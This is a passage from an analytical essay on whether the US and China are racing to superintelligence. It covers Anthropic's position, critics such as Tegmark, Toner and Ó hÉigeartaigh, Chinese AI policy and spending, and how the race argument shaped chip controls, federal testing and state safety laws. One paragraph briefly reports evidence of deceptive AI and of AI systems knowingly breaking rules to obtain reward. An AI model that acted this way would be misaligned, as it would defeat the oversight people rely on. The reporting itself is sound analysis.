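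Some of the company's choices have gone against its commercial interests. Amodei said in February 2026 that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is a real cost, but a small one compared with what the company would gain if its Chinese competitors fell two years behind. The six-week training delay is stronger evidence, because it gave American competitors time to catch up and no law required it.

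Anthropic also uses the fear of China differently from much of the industry. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation, and Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case to the Senate in 2018. Anthropic invokes the same threat while asking for binding tests of its own models. If the company only wanted a useful argument, it would have little reason to support rules that most of its competitors resisted.

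Hiring may affect the debate more than it affects Amodei. Ding was surprised that so few experts had criticised the May paper in its first two weeks. He wrote that many of the people best able to do so already worked for Anthropic or hoped to, including several former Biden officials who had shaped AI policy. Chhabra and others like him already held their views on China when they joined, so the company did not convert them. But hiring them still removes independent critics, and it brings the officials who designed the controls into a company that benefits from them.

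## Safety researchers who rejected the framing, and the evidence on China

Anthropic may have hired some of its potential critics, as Jeffrey Ding suspected. But three people outside the AI companies, all with long experience of AI risk, had already rejected the race framing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at Cambridge, Max Tegmark is a professor at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI, and Helen Toner became interim head of CSET in 2025. If public evidence about China explains why other safety researchers adopted the framing, it should have had some effect on these three as well.

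### Ó hÉigeartaigh and the missing competitor

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about describing AI development as a race, but accepted that the description partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambition to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since taken a harder line. In September 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, published in The Wire China, that American companies were racing one another and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. In a 2026 book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

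He and Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers thought current AI methods were promising but probably not enough to reach AGI. Chinese leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan Project to build it. The leaders wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. A law of April 2025 also promised private companies stronger rights, which would be odd if the government were about to take over their work.

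Ó hÉigeartaigh's view has also changed. In 2018 he said that talk of a race was dangerous whether or not a race existed, and by 2025 he was saying that China was not racing. Other people can check the policies he cites, though a critic could say he was inclined to favor this conclusion. His biography in The Wire China lists an academic post and no government one.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark's research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Dario Amodei proposed his "entente" of democracies in October 2024, and Tegmark attacked the idea the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He wrote that supporters in national-security, AI safety and technology circles privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

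Like Katja Grace in 2023, Tegmark thought an AI race could end with no human winner, and he called it a "suicide race". He thought that if the West raced, China would almost certainly follow and both would cut corners on safety.

His argument depends on AI companies building AGI before anyone learns to control it. He expected this to happen, and he challenged people who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling it. He said any company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because it would want its rivals to have the plan too, in case one of them built AGI first. That does not quite follow, because publishing a method of control might also reveal how to build AGI.

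One reader replied that much of Tegmark's evidence of deceptive AI was weak. Some of his examples tested whether a model could deceive, and in others the developers had not tried to prevent deception. The evidence has become stronger since then. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing the investigations of the 2026 Hugging Face attack.

The same reader also saw a deeper disagreement because Amodei may fear permanent authoritarian rule more than losing control of AI. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that he saw a 50–75% chance of lasting authoritarianism if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs could accept most of what Tegmark says about the dangers and still want the democracies to race.

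Tegmark's argument also depends on what China does, as the values used earlier to illustrate the security dilemma show. A government values winning at 130, a lasting stand-off at 100, domination by its rival at 20 and loss of control at 0. Suppose that whoever builds AGI has a 50% chance of losing control of it, and that the US would win any race it entered. If China holds back, racing is worth 130 × 0.5 = 65 to the US and staying out is worth 100, so the US should stay out. If China presses on, staying out is worth only 20 × 0.5 = 10, so the US does better by racing. Staying out would then be better only if US participation raised the risk of losing control above about 92%, since 130 × 0.08 is roughly 10.

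His case therefore depends not only on the technology being very dangerous but also on whether China would hold back if the US did, or would at least agree to. Another reader of the essay made the same point informally, saying that the winning move was "agreement" and that this differed from refusing to play.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Governments would set national safety standards for it, as they do for drugs and aircraft. He notes that regulators require jet engines to have a failure risk below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors to have a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. Developers would not be allowed to deploy AGI, or even develop it where the danger was extreme, until they could offer similar numerical guarantees.

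Tegmark expects the US and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to do the same. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a dangerous drug mostly harms patients in the country that approves it, whereas uncontrolled AGI may harm everyone. The leaders of a country that allows it may also hope to dominate the world first. Tegmark can answer that no government benefits from a machine it cannot control, but this would restrain Chinese leaders only if they believed it.

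### Toner, from inside the same think tank

Helen Toner was a member of CSET's founding team in 2019 and served on the board of OpenAI's non-profit. In 2018 she spent nine months in Beijing studying Mandarin and the Chinese AI industry, and in July 2025 she returned to China for an AI conference in Shanghai. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she says she has her "feet in two worlds". She comes from the AI safety community, but most of her CSET colleagues are not convinced that AGI is coming soon.

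On 25 September 2025 she told Robert Wiblin, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that it was not clear the US was racing China to AGI. She agreed that the two countries were competing, but said that a race has a finish line and whoever crosses it second gets nothing. AI that improves itself might create such a finish line. AI might also improve gradually and spread through many uses, in which case being slightly ahead on a particular day would matter little. She thought that assuming a winner-take-all race would make risky decisions too easy to justify.

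She also criticized the chip controls that CSET's research had influenced. She thought the original case for restricting chipmaking equipment was sound, because the restrictions exploited a real chokepoint. In her view, the government then put too much effort into restricting the chips themselves and implemented the equipment controls poorly. Officials never agreed on what the controls were for, partly because "China bad" was one of the few things everyone in Washington could accept.

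Toner doubts that a US lead would last. She told Wiblin that the US was not on track to stop China stealing its best models, so theft could quickly wipe out whatever the US had gained by moving fast. Rendall and colleagues cite an August 2026 interview with her for much the same point.

She was closer to government than Ó hÉigeartaigh or Tegmark. CSET briefs policymakers and works with their staff on legislation, and it advised the Biden administration closely on controls over American investment abroad. She also rejects less of the race framing than the other two do. She accepts that the US and China are competing and supports limits on equipment, so her policy overlaps with Tarun Chhabra's, though she disagrees with him about chips and about what the US would gain from a lead.

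### What the dissenters can prove

Toner had six years of regular contact with security officials and did not adopt the race framing. Her career counts against a simple version of capture, in which such contact is enough to make a safety researcher adopt it. She read much the same Chinese material as Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, at the same institution and with the same funder, so a person can know the public evidence well without reaching their conclusion.

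Toner's example is weaker evidence of what happens to people inside government, because she stayed outside it. She may have lacked classified information that Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan could see in the White House. They also wanted to restrict China's access to chip technology before they worked there, so their White House jobs cannot be why their views differ from hers. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, thinks CSET exists only because its funders trusted Matheny when he told them that China's progress in AI mattered. If he is right, the most important persuasion happened before 2019, when Matheny, a former intelligence official, convinced a foundation.

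Ó hÉigeartaigh and Tegmark are weaker comparisons. Tegmark's 2024 argument was about the difficulty of controlling AI and contained almost no evidence about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke know Chinese policy well, but they were not advising the people deciding about chips. All three appear here because they disagree with the race framing, so their views don't show how common disagreement is. Measuring that would require listing the people who worked on AI risk in, say, 2019, and comparing the later views of those who joined governments or AI companies with those of the rest.

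The researchers who reject the race framing also have interests in the debate. Ó hÉigeartaigh built part of his reputation on warning against race talk, and Tegmark's institute campaigns for the restraint he recommends. Toner's organization, CSET, needs officials with different opinions to trust its research, which gives her a reason to avoid alarming claims about either China or AGI.

Researchers who reject the race framing could also lose friends by changing their minds. Tegmark later wrote that the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps, one of which wanted to race to superintelligence "safely". *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, which shared his post on the EA Forum, complained that most of effective altruism's money, power and influence was in that camp. Its writer no longer identified with the movement for this reason, and expected readers to vote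 the post down. A researcher in Tegmark's circle who came to favour an American lead would presumably face similar disapproval from that circle, so social pressure can keep people from changing their minds as well as push them to.

### A study that puts companies at the centre

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper dated 28 April 2026, offers an explanation of how the race framing spread. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote it with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell, and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. Liu based much of her Transformer article on the paper.

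Liu's article gives a historical account from 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI, to the spring of 2026. Liu compares what technology companies and their allies said about China in congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements and submissions to government with the contracts and policies they wanted. This comparison can show who promoted the framing and who profited from it, but not which officials would have believed it anyway.

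Companies and investors are the most prominent promoters of the race framing in Liu's article. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, says that either America or its adversaries will "own AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules on training data. Liu also names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, CSET, RAND, Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Eric Schmidt and his think tank.

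In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. The episode complicates the idea that government officials taught safety researchers to fear China, because here an AI developer was promoting the race framing to officials, and at least one of them was sceptical.

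Capture can also happen inside a company. Aschenbrenner adopted his view of a government AGI project after working at an AI lab, and Amodei runs an AI lab. The colleagues whose respect they wanted were more likely to be engineers and investors than generals. A study of company lobbying cannot show whether this affected them, but it is a reason to look for pressure in San Francisco as well as in Washington.

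Even so, the companies were selling the idea to a government that already cared about it. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior team had come back to China. The administration's chip controls also reduced the sales of Nvidia, one of the richest technology companies. Industry lobbying explains the push for military contracts and lighter regulation much better than it explains those controls.

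Two of the four authors work for organisations funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation that launched CSET. It is Transformer's main funder and also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Liu discloses all this and still criticises the foundation's grantees, naming them among those who shaped Biden's policy. An author with a different funder might have given those grantees a larger role in the story.

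### What Beijing has planned and paid for

Companies can exaggerate a real threat, so the profits of Palantir and Scale do not show what China is doing. China certainly competes in AI, in that it wants better models, more customers and a stronger army, but racing to superintelligence would mean hurrying to build AI far beyond human ability before the US does. The 2024 congressional commission claimed that China was already racing towards AGI, while Aschenbrenner claimed only that it might start once its leaders understood what AGI meant.

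China's own plans are the clearest evidence against the commission. The AI+ Initiative, which Liu calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the official People's Daily, China's state planning commission compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades without giving one country permanent control of it.

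The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 goes a little further. It says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit to any particular approach. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which is less ambitious than a machine that matches people at most mental work. The plan is some evidence of growing interest in AGI, but it is very far from a crash programme.

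A government could leave its most important project out of a published plan, but it would find the computing power harder to hide. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing resources, a step Liu considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. "Necessary" is too strong, since a state could also fund one favoured company heavily, and American companies are racing without any centralisation by Washington. The absence of centralised compute is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but much weaker evidence about what individual Chinese companies are doing.

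China also spends much less. Zhipu AI, one of its leading developers, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including its public share offering, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, cited reports that Alibaba would raise its AI spending above a planned $50 billion and that large American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan said the US "would hold the decisive advantage" if the contest were only about computing power and AGI. Wang had once told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US. He may have been counting something different, but in these company figures the US spends far more.

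Low spending could mean either that China does not want to race or that it cannot buy the chips it would need. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says it would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital, to bet everything on scaling up. This describes how China is adapting to its constraints but leaves open what it would do without them.

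A better test came when the US decided to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Alvin Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese government then required companies to get its approval before buying them, and that remarks by Howard Lutnick suggested none had been sold. If Beijing had thought the next two years would decide the world's future, it would surely have bought every chip it could. What it did is much what we would expect from a government that wanted its own chip industry to grow and thought it had time. The episode is among the strongest evidence that Beijing is not in a short race to superintelligence, though it is consistent with a long contest.

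Graylin has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, and he wants narrower export controls, which would suit many such companies. He concedes that policymakers may have intelligence the public has not seen, and that controls might gain time in a war.

### What Chinese laboratories want and can do

The best evidence for the race framing is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) contrasts Chinese technology leaders and researchers, who talk openly about AGI, with policymakers, who do not seem focused on racing to it.

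These statements contradict the strongest version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, that the race is only among American companies. Some Chinese companies also want to build AGI, even if they have less money and fewer chips. However, people working on AI in China do not all agree on what AGI is. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world, so their approach involves robots as well as larger language models.

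The companies' aims and the government's could also move closer together. Graylin rejects the idea that the government directs Chinese AI, but he says it can steer private firms when it sees critical interests at stake, and that it recently pressed leading labs to make their models work well on Chinese chips. If Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence was near, they would have companies ready to pursue it.

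How close those companies are to the American frontier depends on who measures it and when.

| Estimate by | Date | Chinese models behind by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | September 2025 | About nine months, possibly more | Chinese responses to OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Two to three months | Leading models in each country |
| AISI | 2026 | Four to seven months | Two open Chinese models against closed ones |
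| Epoch | 2026 | About seven months | Average gap between the two countries |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Rarely more than six to 12 months | His own estimate of the American lead |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. DeepSeek released R1 only three months after OpenAI's comparable o1, and many observers said the gap had closed. OpenAI then moved on to stronger models, and Toner estimated that the gap was soon much wider than before. Graylin's low figure may also come partly from benchmarks. He writes that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year scored within a few per cent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. But a few points on a test can represent months of work.

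A gap of a few months matters to anyone who wants the US to stay ahead, because it shows that China can follow closely. It gives almost no evidence of whether the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence, since a country can copy a rival's products for ordinary commercial reasons. But a close follower might end up with superintelligence soon after the US without ever deciding to race for it. Steve Hsu's contacts in China, whose views Gwern relayed in 2024, expected to catch up in roughly this way. Amodei worries that the democracies will be overtaken if they slow down, so China's ability to follow matters more to him than its present intentions.

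China's military use of AI is evidence of general competition. CSET has analysed about 3,000 AI contracts from the Chinese army, so the army is clearly buying the technology. But it has to put AI into service to gain from it. Graylin says that the Pentagon can take more than a year to certify a model for sensitive work, and he cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. He thinks Chinese agencies have far fewer such delays. If so, China could gain a military advantage with weaker models, even if the United States lengthened its lead in research.

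Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that the US is obsessed with AGI while China competes in several areas at once. Transformer quotes his view that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into the physical world. Graylin makes a similar argument with a parable about two hunters, who can catch a stag together or hares alone. He says America is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares. The difference in priorities he describes is real, but the parable fits badly, because in the standard version a lone hunter cannot catch the stag, whereas American companies do not need China's help to build superintelligence.

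### Tighter control since the spring of 2026

Some events since early 2026 suggest that Beijing increasingly sees AI as a strategic asset. Zhang (2026) reads DeepSeek's release of its V4 model on 24 April as a sign of the government's push for independence in everything from software to chips. Days later, China's planning commission blocked Meta's proposed purchase of Manus, an AI company that started in China. Similar signs had appeared earlier. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the US, and the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment.

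Rendall and colleagues point out that the world has not yet seen the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Blocking a foreign takeover and discouraging travel are small steps in that direction. But Chinese companies still let anyone download many of their best models, and Graylin notes that they usually publish detailed technical papers with each major release. If China's leaders expected a secret lead to bring lasting dominance, they would have good reason to stop this. They may do so later, and Alibaba is already debating whether open models cost it too much revenue. For now, though, this openness is hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive strategic advantage.

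Chinese officials have not announced such a race either. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, they and state media complained about containment and fearmongering, but did not claim that China would reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They add that they can judge only its public conduct, and cite an October 2025 NBC News story with a headline about China starting to talk about superintelligence.

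Few people outside governments have closely studied how AGI would affect the US–China rivalry. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by CNAS, a Washington security think tank, observes that this question has been studied less rigorously than the technology itself. The commission's claim that China was already racing looks wrong on the public evidence. Aschenbrenner's warning that China might start racing is still untested, and nothing about the AI+ Initiative can refute it.

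### China's record on safety

The dissenters disagree about how seriously China takes the dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw a "strong appetite for cooperation" with the US. Chinese officials have been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, and a major party resolution in 2024 proposed an oversight system for AI security. In February 2025, leading Chinese scientists and policy experts launched an association, with government support, as a counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced a global AI governance plan that called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

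Toner was much less hopeful the month their article appeared. She told Wiblin that when the two governments met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, the Americans sent some of their best specialists, while the Chinese sent diplomats who were experts on America and knew almost nothing about AI. Many American officials also remember Xi Jinping's 2015 promise to stop stealing companies' trade secrets, which they believe China broke within months. Toner told ChinaTalk about another discussion, where the Chinese organisers could not agree among themselves whether to concentrate on superintelligence or include broader questions of development.

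The US has contributed to the distance between the two countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. China's decision to send diplomats to Geneva may therefore reflect the general state of US–China relations as much as indifference to AI risk.

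Graylin describes Chinese AI as one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, with the government reviewing models before their public release. This contradicts the claim of some American companies that regulation would give the lead to an unregulated China. But it does not establish that Chinese models are safe. Some of the Chinese requirements concern political censorship, which does not prevent a model from helping someone plan a cyberattack. Anthropic also pointed out that few leading Chinese labs had published safety evaluations by 2025.

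Tegmark's strategy depends on Chinese leaders believing that uncontrolled AGI would endanger them too. In the autumn of 2025, Toner saw little sign that they expected AGI soon. Leaders who do not expect AGI soon have little reason to race for it, but also little reason to pursue a treaty limiting it.

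## What the framing gained and cost for safety policy

Safety researchers might have a practical reason to adopt the race framing even if China is not racing towards superintelligence, because the framing may win support for safety measures that officials would otherwise ignore. By November 2026, safety researchers had got some of what they wanted on chip controls, government testing and cyberattacks. But opponents of safety rules had used the race with China as an argument against a California bill, state AI laws in general and a federal order on testing.

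### Support for chip controls

The framing deserves most credit for the chip controls, because they are meant to hold China back. Support for the controls has outlasted the administration that wrote the 2022 rule. The House passed a bill introduced by Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, to extend them to remote access, which lets Chinese companies rent the computing power of restricted chips in other countries. Senators have also proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

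Even here the framing had help, since a general wish to contain China had already led the first Trump administration to restrict Huawei.

The controls are less clearly a gain for safety, since they do not make American companies use the extra time carefully. Four years after the 2022 rule, federal testing of American models was still voluntary, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation. The framing had helped to restrict China but had not led Congress to require much of American developers.

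### Testing and the alarm over Mythos

Trump cancelled President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the institute that tested AI models survived under a new name, CAISI. The race framing may have helped save it, since its new job of assessing Chinese models made it useful to people who wanted to beat China. But the institute already did national-security work under Biden, and that might have been enough to save it.

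The center's position remained weak in any case. Gold and Holmes (2026) noted in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that by 21 May 2026, that month's announcement of the center's new testing agreements with technology companies had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

A more obvious cause of official concern about AI and cyberattacks is Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic limited access to it in April because it could find and exploit software flaws. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger, according to WTOP's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Some cybersecurity experts thought the fears were overstated. But even David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, who opposed government approval of new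 models, accepted that the concern was legitimate.

Mythos was an American model, and the banks would have had the same problem if China had no AI industry. Officials were responding to a demonstration of what AI could do to the country's own computers. The national-security framing was enough to explain their concern.

Biological risks got less attention. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses only cyber abilities to decide which models qualify for government review. It does not mention biology. Officials can still examine biological risks through CAISI's agreements with companies, but that testing began under Biden, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes.

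### The order that Trump postponed

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, at a ceremony with the heads of AI companies, but he called it off that day. He explained to reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, 2026, *Trump delays AI order over concerns about China race*).

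Reporters disagree about who changed Trump's mind. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* relays reports that Sacks phoned Trump that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the US in its race with China. White House staff had thought Sacks supported it. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called. Musk denied this, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the decision. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* nevertheless names all three, citing people familiar with the matter, and says they found allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

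The reviews would have been voluntary, and the leaked draft expressly ruled out reading the order as a licensing requirement. Sacks feared that a later government might make the reviews compulsory. He also argued that official approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic was already keeping Mythos from the public. But another developer with a similar model could have chosen to release it.

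Trump signed the revised order 12 days later. The main known change cut the review period from up to 90 days to up to 30, according to KIOS's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The argument about China therefore seems to have delayed the order by 12 days and reduced the time for testing by up to two-thirds. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because the 30 days come before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so the government may have longer before the public can use it.

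China also cannot explain the whole reduction. Some companies had asked for a 14-day review before Trump cancelled the ceremony, and technology firms had a commercial reason to want their products released sooner. The industry was not united against the order, since OpenAI supported it. Trump cited China, but a president who wanted to please investors or avoid regulation could have given the same reason.

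The episode is still a serious problem for the strategic defence of the race framing. Administration officials had written a voluntary measure in national security terms, citing a cyber threat that most of them took seriously, yet an argument about the American lead was enough to stop it for a while.

### California and the campaign against state laws

Opponents of regulation had already used this argument in California. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Some opponents warned that the bill would help China catch up. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that AI should be governed by federal rules instead because of its implications for American competitiveness and national security.

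Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The China argument was part of the campaign, but the veto gives little evidence that it decided the outcome.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how the ban's supporters warned that the US would otherwise lose an AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Almost every senator wanted the US to stay ahead of China, so the vote shows that politicians can accept the race framing and still refuse to give up safety rules for it.

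The White House then tried to limit state laws without Congress. It issued an executive order on a national AI policy, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. In early June 2026, members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would set federal rules and temporarily override some state ones. The campaign has created legal uncertainty, but it has not stopped the two states most important to AI safety from legislating. California and New York have meanwhile passed laws on the most advanced models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Semafor reports that the White House allowed OpenAI to keep seeking state regulation.

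### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that removing safety rules would be a mistake even if the US and China are racing. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the opposite view, that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He says this view makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow innovation substantially, and a country that races without those rules ends up more secure.

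Abiri disputes that a US lead would last, citing a benchmark comparison in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If China can copy an advantage within months, he argues, the US should not permanently give up safety to get it. The comparison, like others based on benchmarks, probably exaggerates how far China caught up. A supporter of racing could also reply that a short lead makes every month more valuable. Abiri's argument still holds if the US needs defences against dangerous AI whichever country has it first, because a government that used its lead to move faster will have fewer defences in place when rivals acquire the same abilities soon afterwards.

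Abiri claims that good regulation often speeds up innovation, because companies know what the law requires and investors face less uncertainty. He writes that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. This gives regulation too much credit, because both companies also needed better batteries, capital and skilled management. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That finding is enough for his argument, because a rule can be worth adopting even if it makes companies slightly less competitive.

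He tests the promise of greater security over three periods. In the near term, he worries about cyberattacks and machine-generated misinformation on a huge scale. After that, AI could help small groups design a more dangerous virus, obtain its DNA and spread it. In the long term, competition might lead countries to deploy AGI that they cannot control. He argues that deregulation removes protections against each of these dangers. Those protections include labels showing where content came from, screening of DNA orders and evaluations of new models.

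Some of these protections would work whatever China does. If American suppliers screen orders for dangerous DNA, they make an attack in the US harder even if no Chinese supplier does the same. But strict American rules on AGI would not stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of its own system, and they might let that laboratory build AGI first. Abiri's case is therefore strongest for the hazards that governments already know how to regulate, and weakest for AGI, the hazard that makes people most anxious to win the race.

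### Alexander's estimate of what safety costs

The blogger Scott Alexander accepted the race framing for the sake of argument in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that the US had ten times as much computing power as China, which amounted to a lead of one to two years. He then asked how much of that lead the proposed safety laws would use up.

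California's SB 53, the law that followed SB 1047, and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. Alexander estimated that such testing would cost a company like OpenAI about $25 million, at most 0.1% of the $25–75 billion needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He allowed another 1% for future requirements, such as independent audits and chips that report their location.

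If training costs 2% more, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times. If each tenfold increase in computing power is worth one to two years, as Alexander's figures suggest, this shortens the lead by three to six days, since the base-ten logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0086.

Selling chips to China would shorten the US lead far more. Alexander cites a projection by the think tank IFP that the US would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large legal sales could cut the ratio to about two. A twofold advantage is worth about 0.3 of a tenfold one, so on the same assumption the lead would shrink from 12–24 months to roughly four to seven. These projections cover the computing power each country adds in a year, and the ratio of their totals would change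 more slowly. But even a tenth of that loss would be much more than a few days.

Alexander's calculation works for the laws he describes, which mostly require companies to write things down and run tests, but not for rules that make developers wait. A 90-day review causes a 90-day delay even if it is inexpensive, and Epoch estimates that China is only about seven months behind. Some of that delay would not reduce the lead, because Chinese labs cannot yet copy the model under review. But Alexander concedes that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially.

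He also distinguishes model safety laws from Colorado's law, which requires institutions such as schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI for discrimination every year and tell the people it affects. Thousands of organizations that use AI, many of them small, bear the cost. Alexander expects China to compete mainly by using AI in factories, drones and public services, so he thinks a rule that discourages ordinary use could hurt the US more than requiring a few rich companies to test their models. If he is right, someone who takes the race seriously has more reason to oppose Colorado's law than SB 53.

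Safety rules might lengthen the US lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and those protections could keep out Chinese spies as well as hostile AI. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander also argues that modest rules now could prevent a small disaster that would frighten governments into much harsher rules. He gives no probabilities for these effects, and they are less certain than his cost estimates.

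Alexander ends by telling hawks that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because they do not want dictators to control superintelligence. Tegmark and Ó hÉigeartaigh would not accept that description. Alexander's figures do not depend on it, so readers who oppose the race can still use them.

### Selling chips in order to win

Alexander found it strange that Sacks cited China to oppose safety rules while also working to loosen the controls on chips. If computing power decides the race, loosening those controls would shorten the US lead by months, while the safety rules would shorten it by only days. Alexander thought that people like Sacks already believed regulation was harmful and had added China to their case against it.

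The race framing does not settle whether the US should sell AI chips to China, because people who want the US to win define winning differently. Sacks defined it as a world that runs on American technology. By that measure, the US gains when a Chinese company buys Nvidia's chips and writes its software for them, and loses when a ban drives that company to Huawei. Jake Sullivan and Tarun Chhabra wanted the largest possible gap between American and Chinese AI, so by their measure the same sale is a loss.

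Trump's policy moved between these positions. In April 2025 his administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier limits. That summer Trump agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which had usually refused licences for such chips, began reviewing applications case by case.

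That was still broadly the position on 20 November 2026, when Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The H20 is weaker, so it is below that limit.

Bessent also said China had ordered few H200s. Because Beijing was reluctant to buy, the US avoided most of the loss Alexander feared. That reluctance also supports his prediction that China would keep developing its own chips even if it had access to American ones. Sacks could answer that Chinese companies had already learned from years of export controls not to depend on American suppliers.

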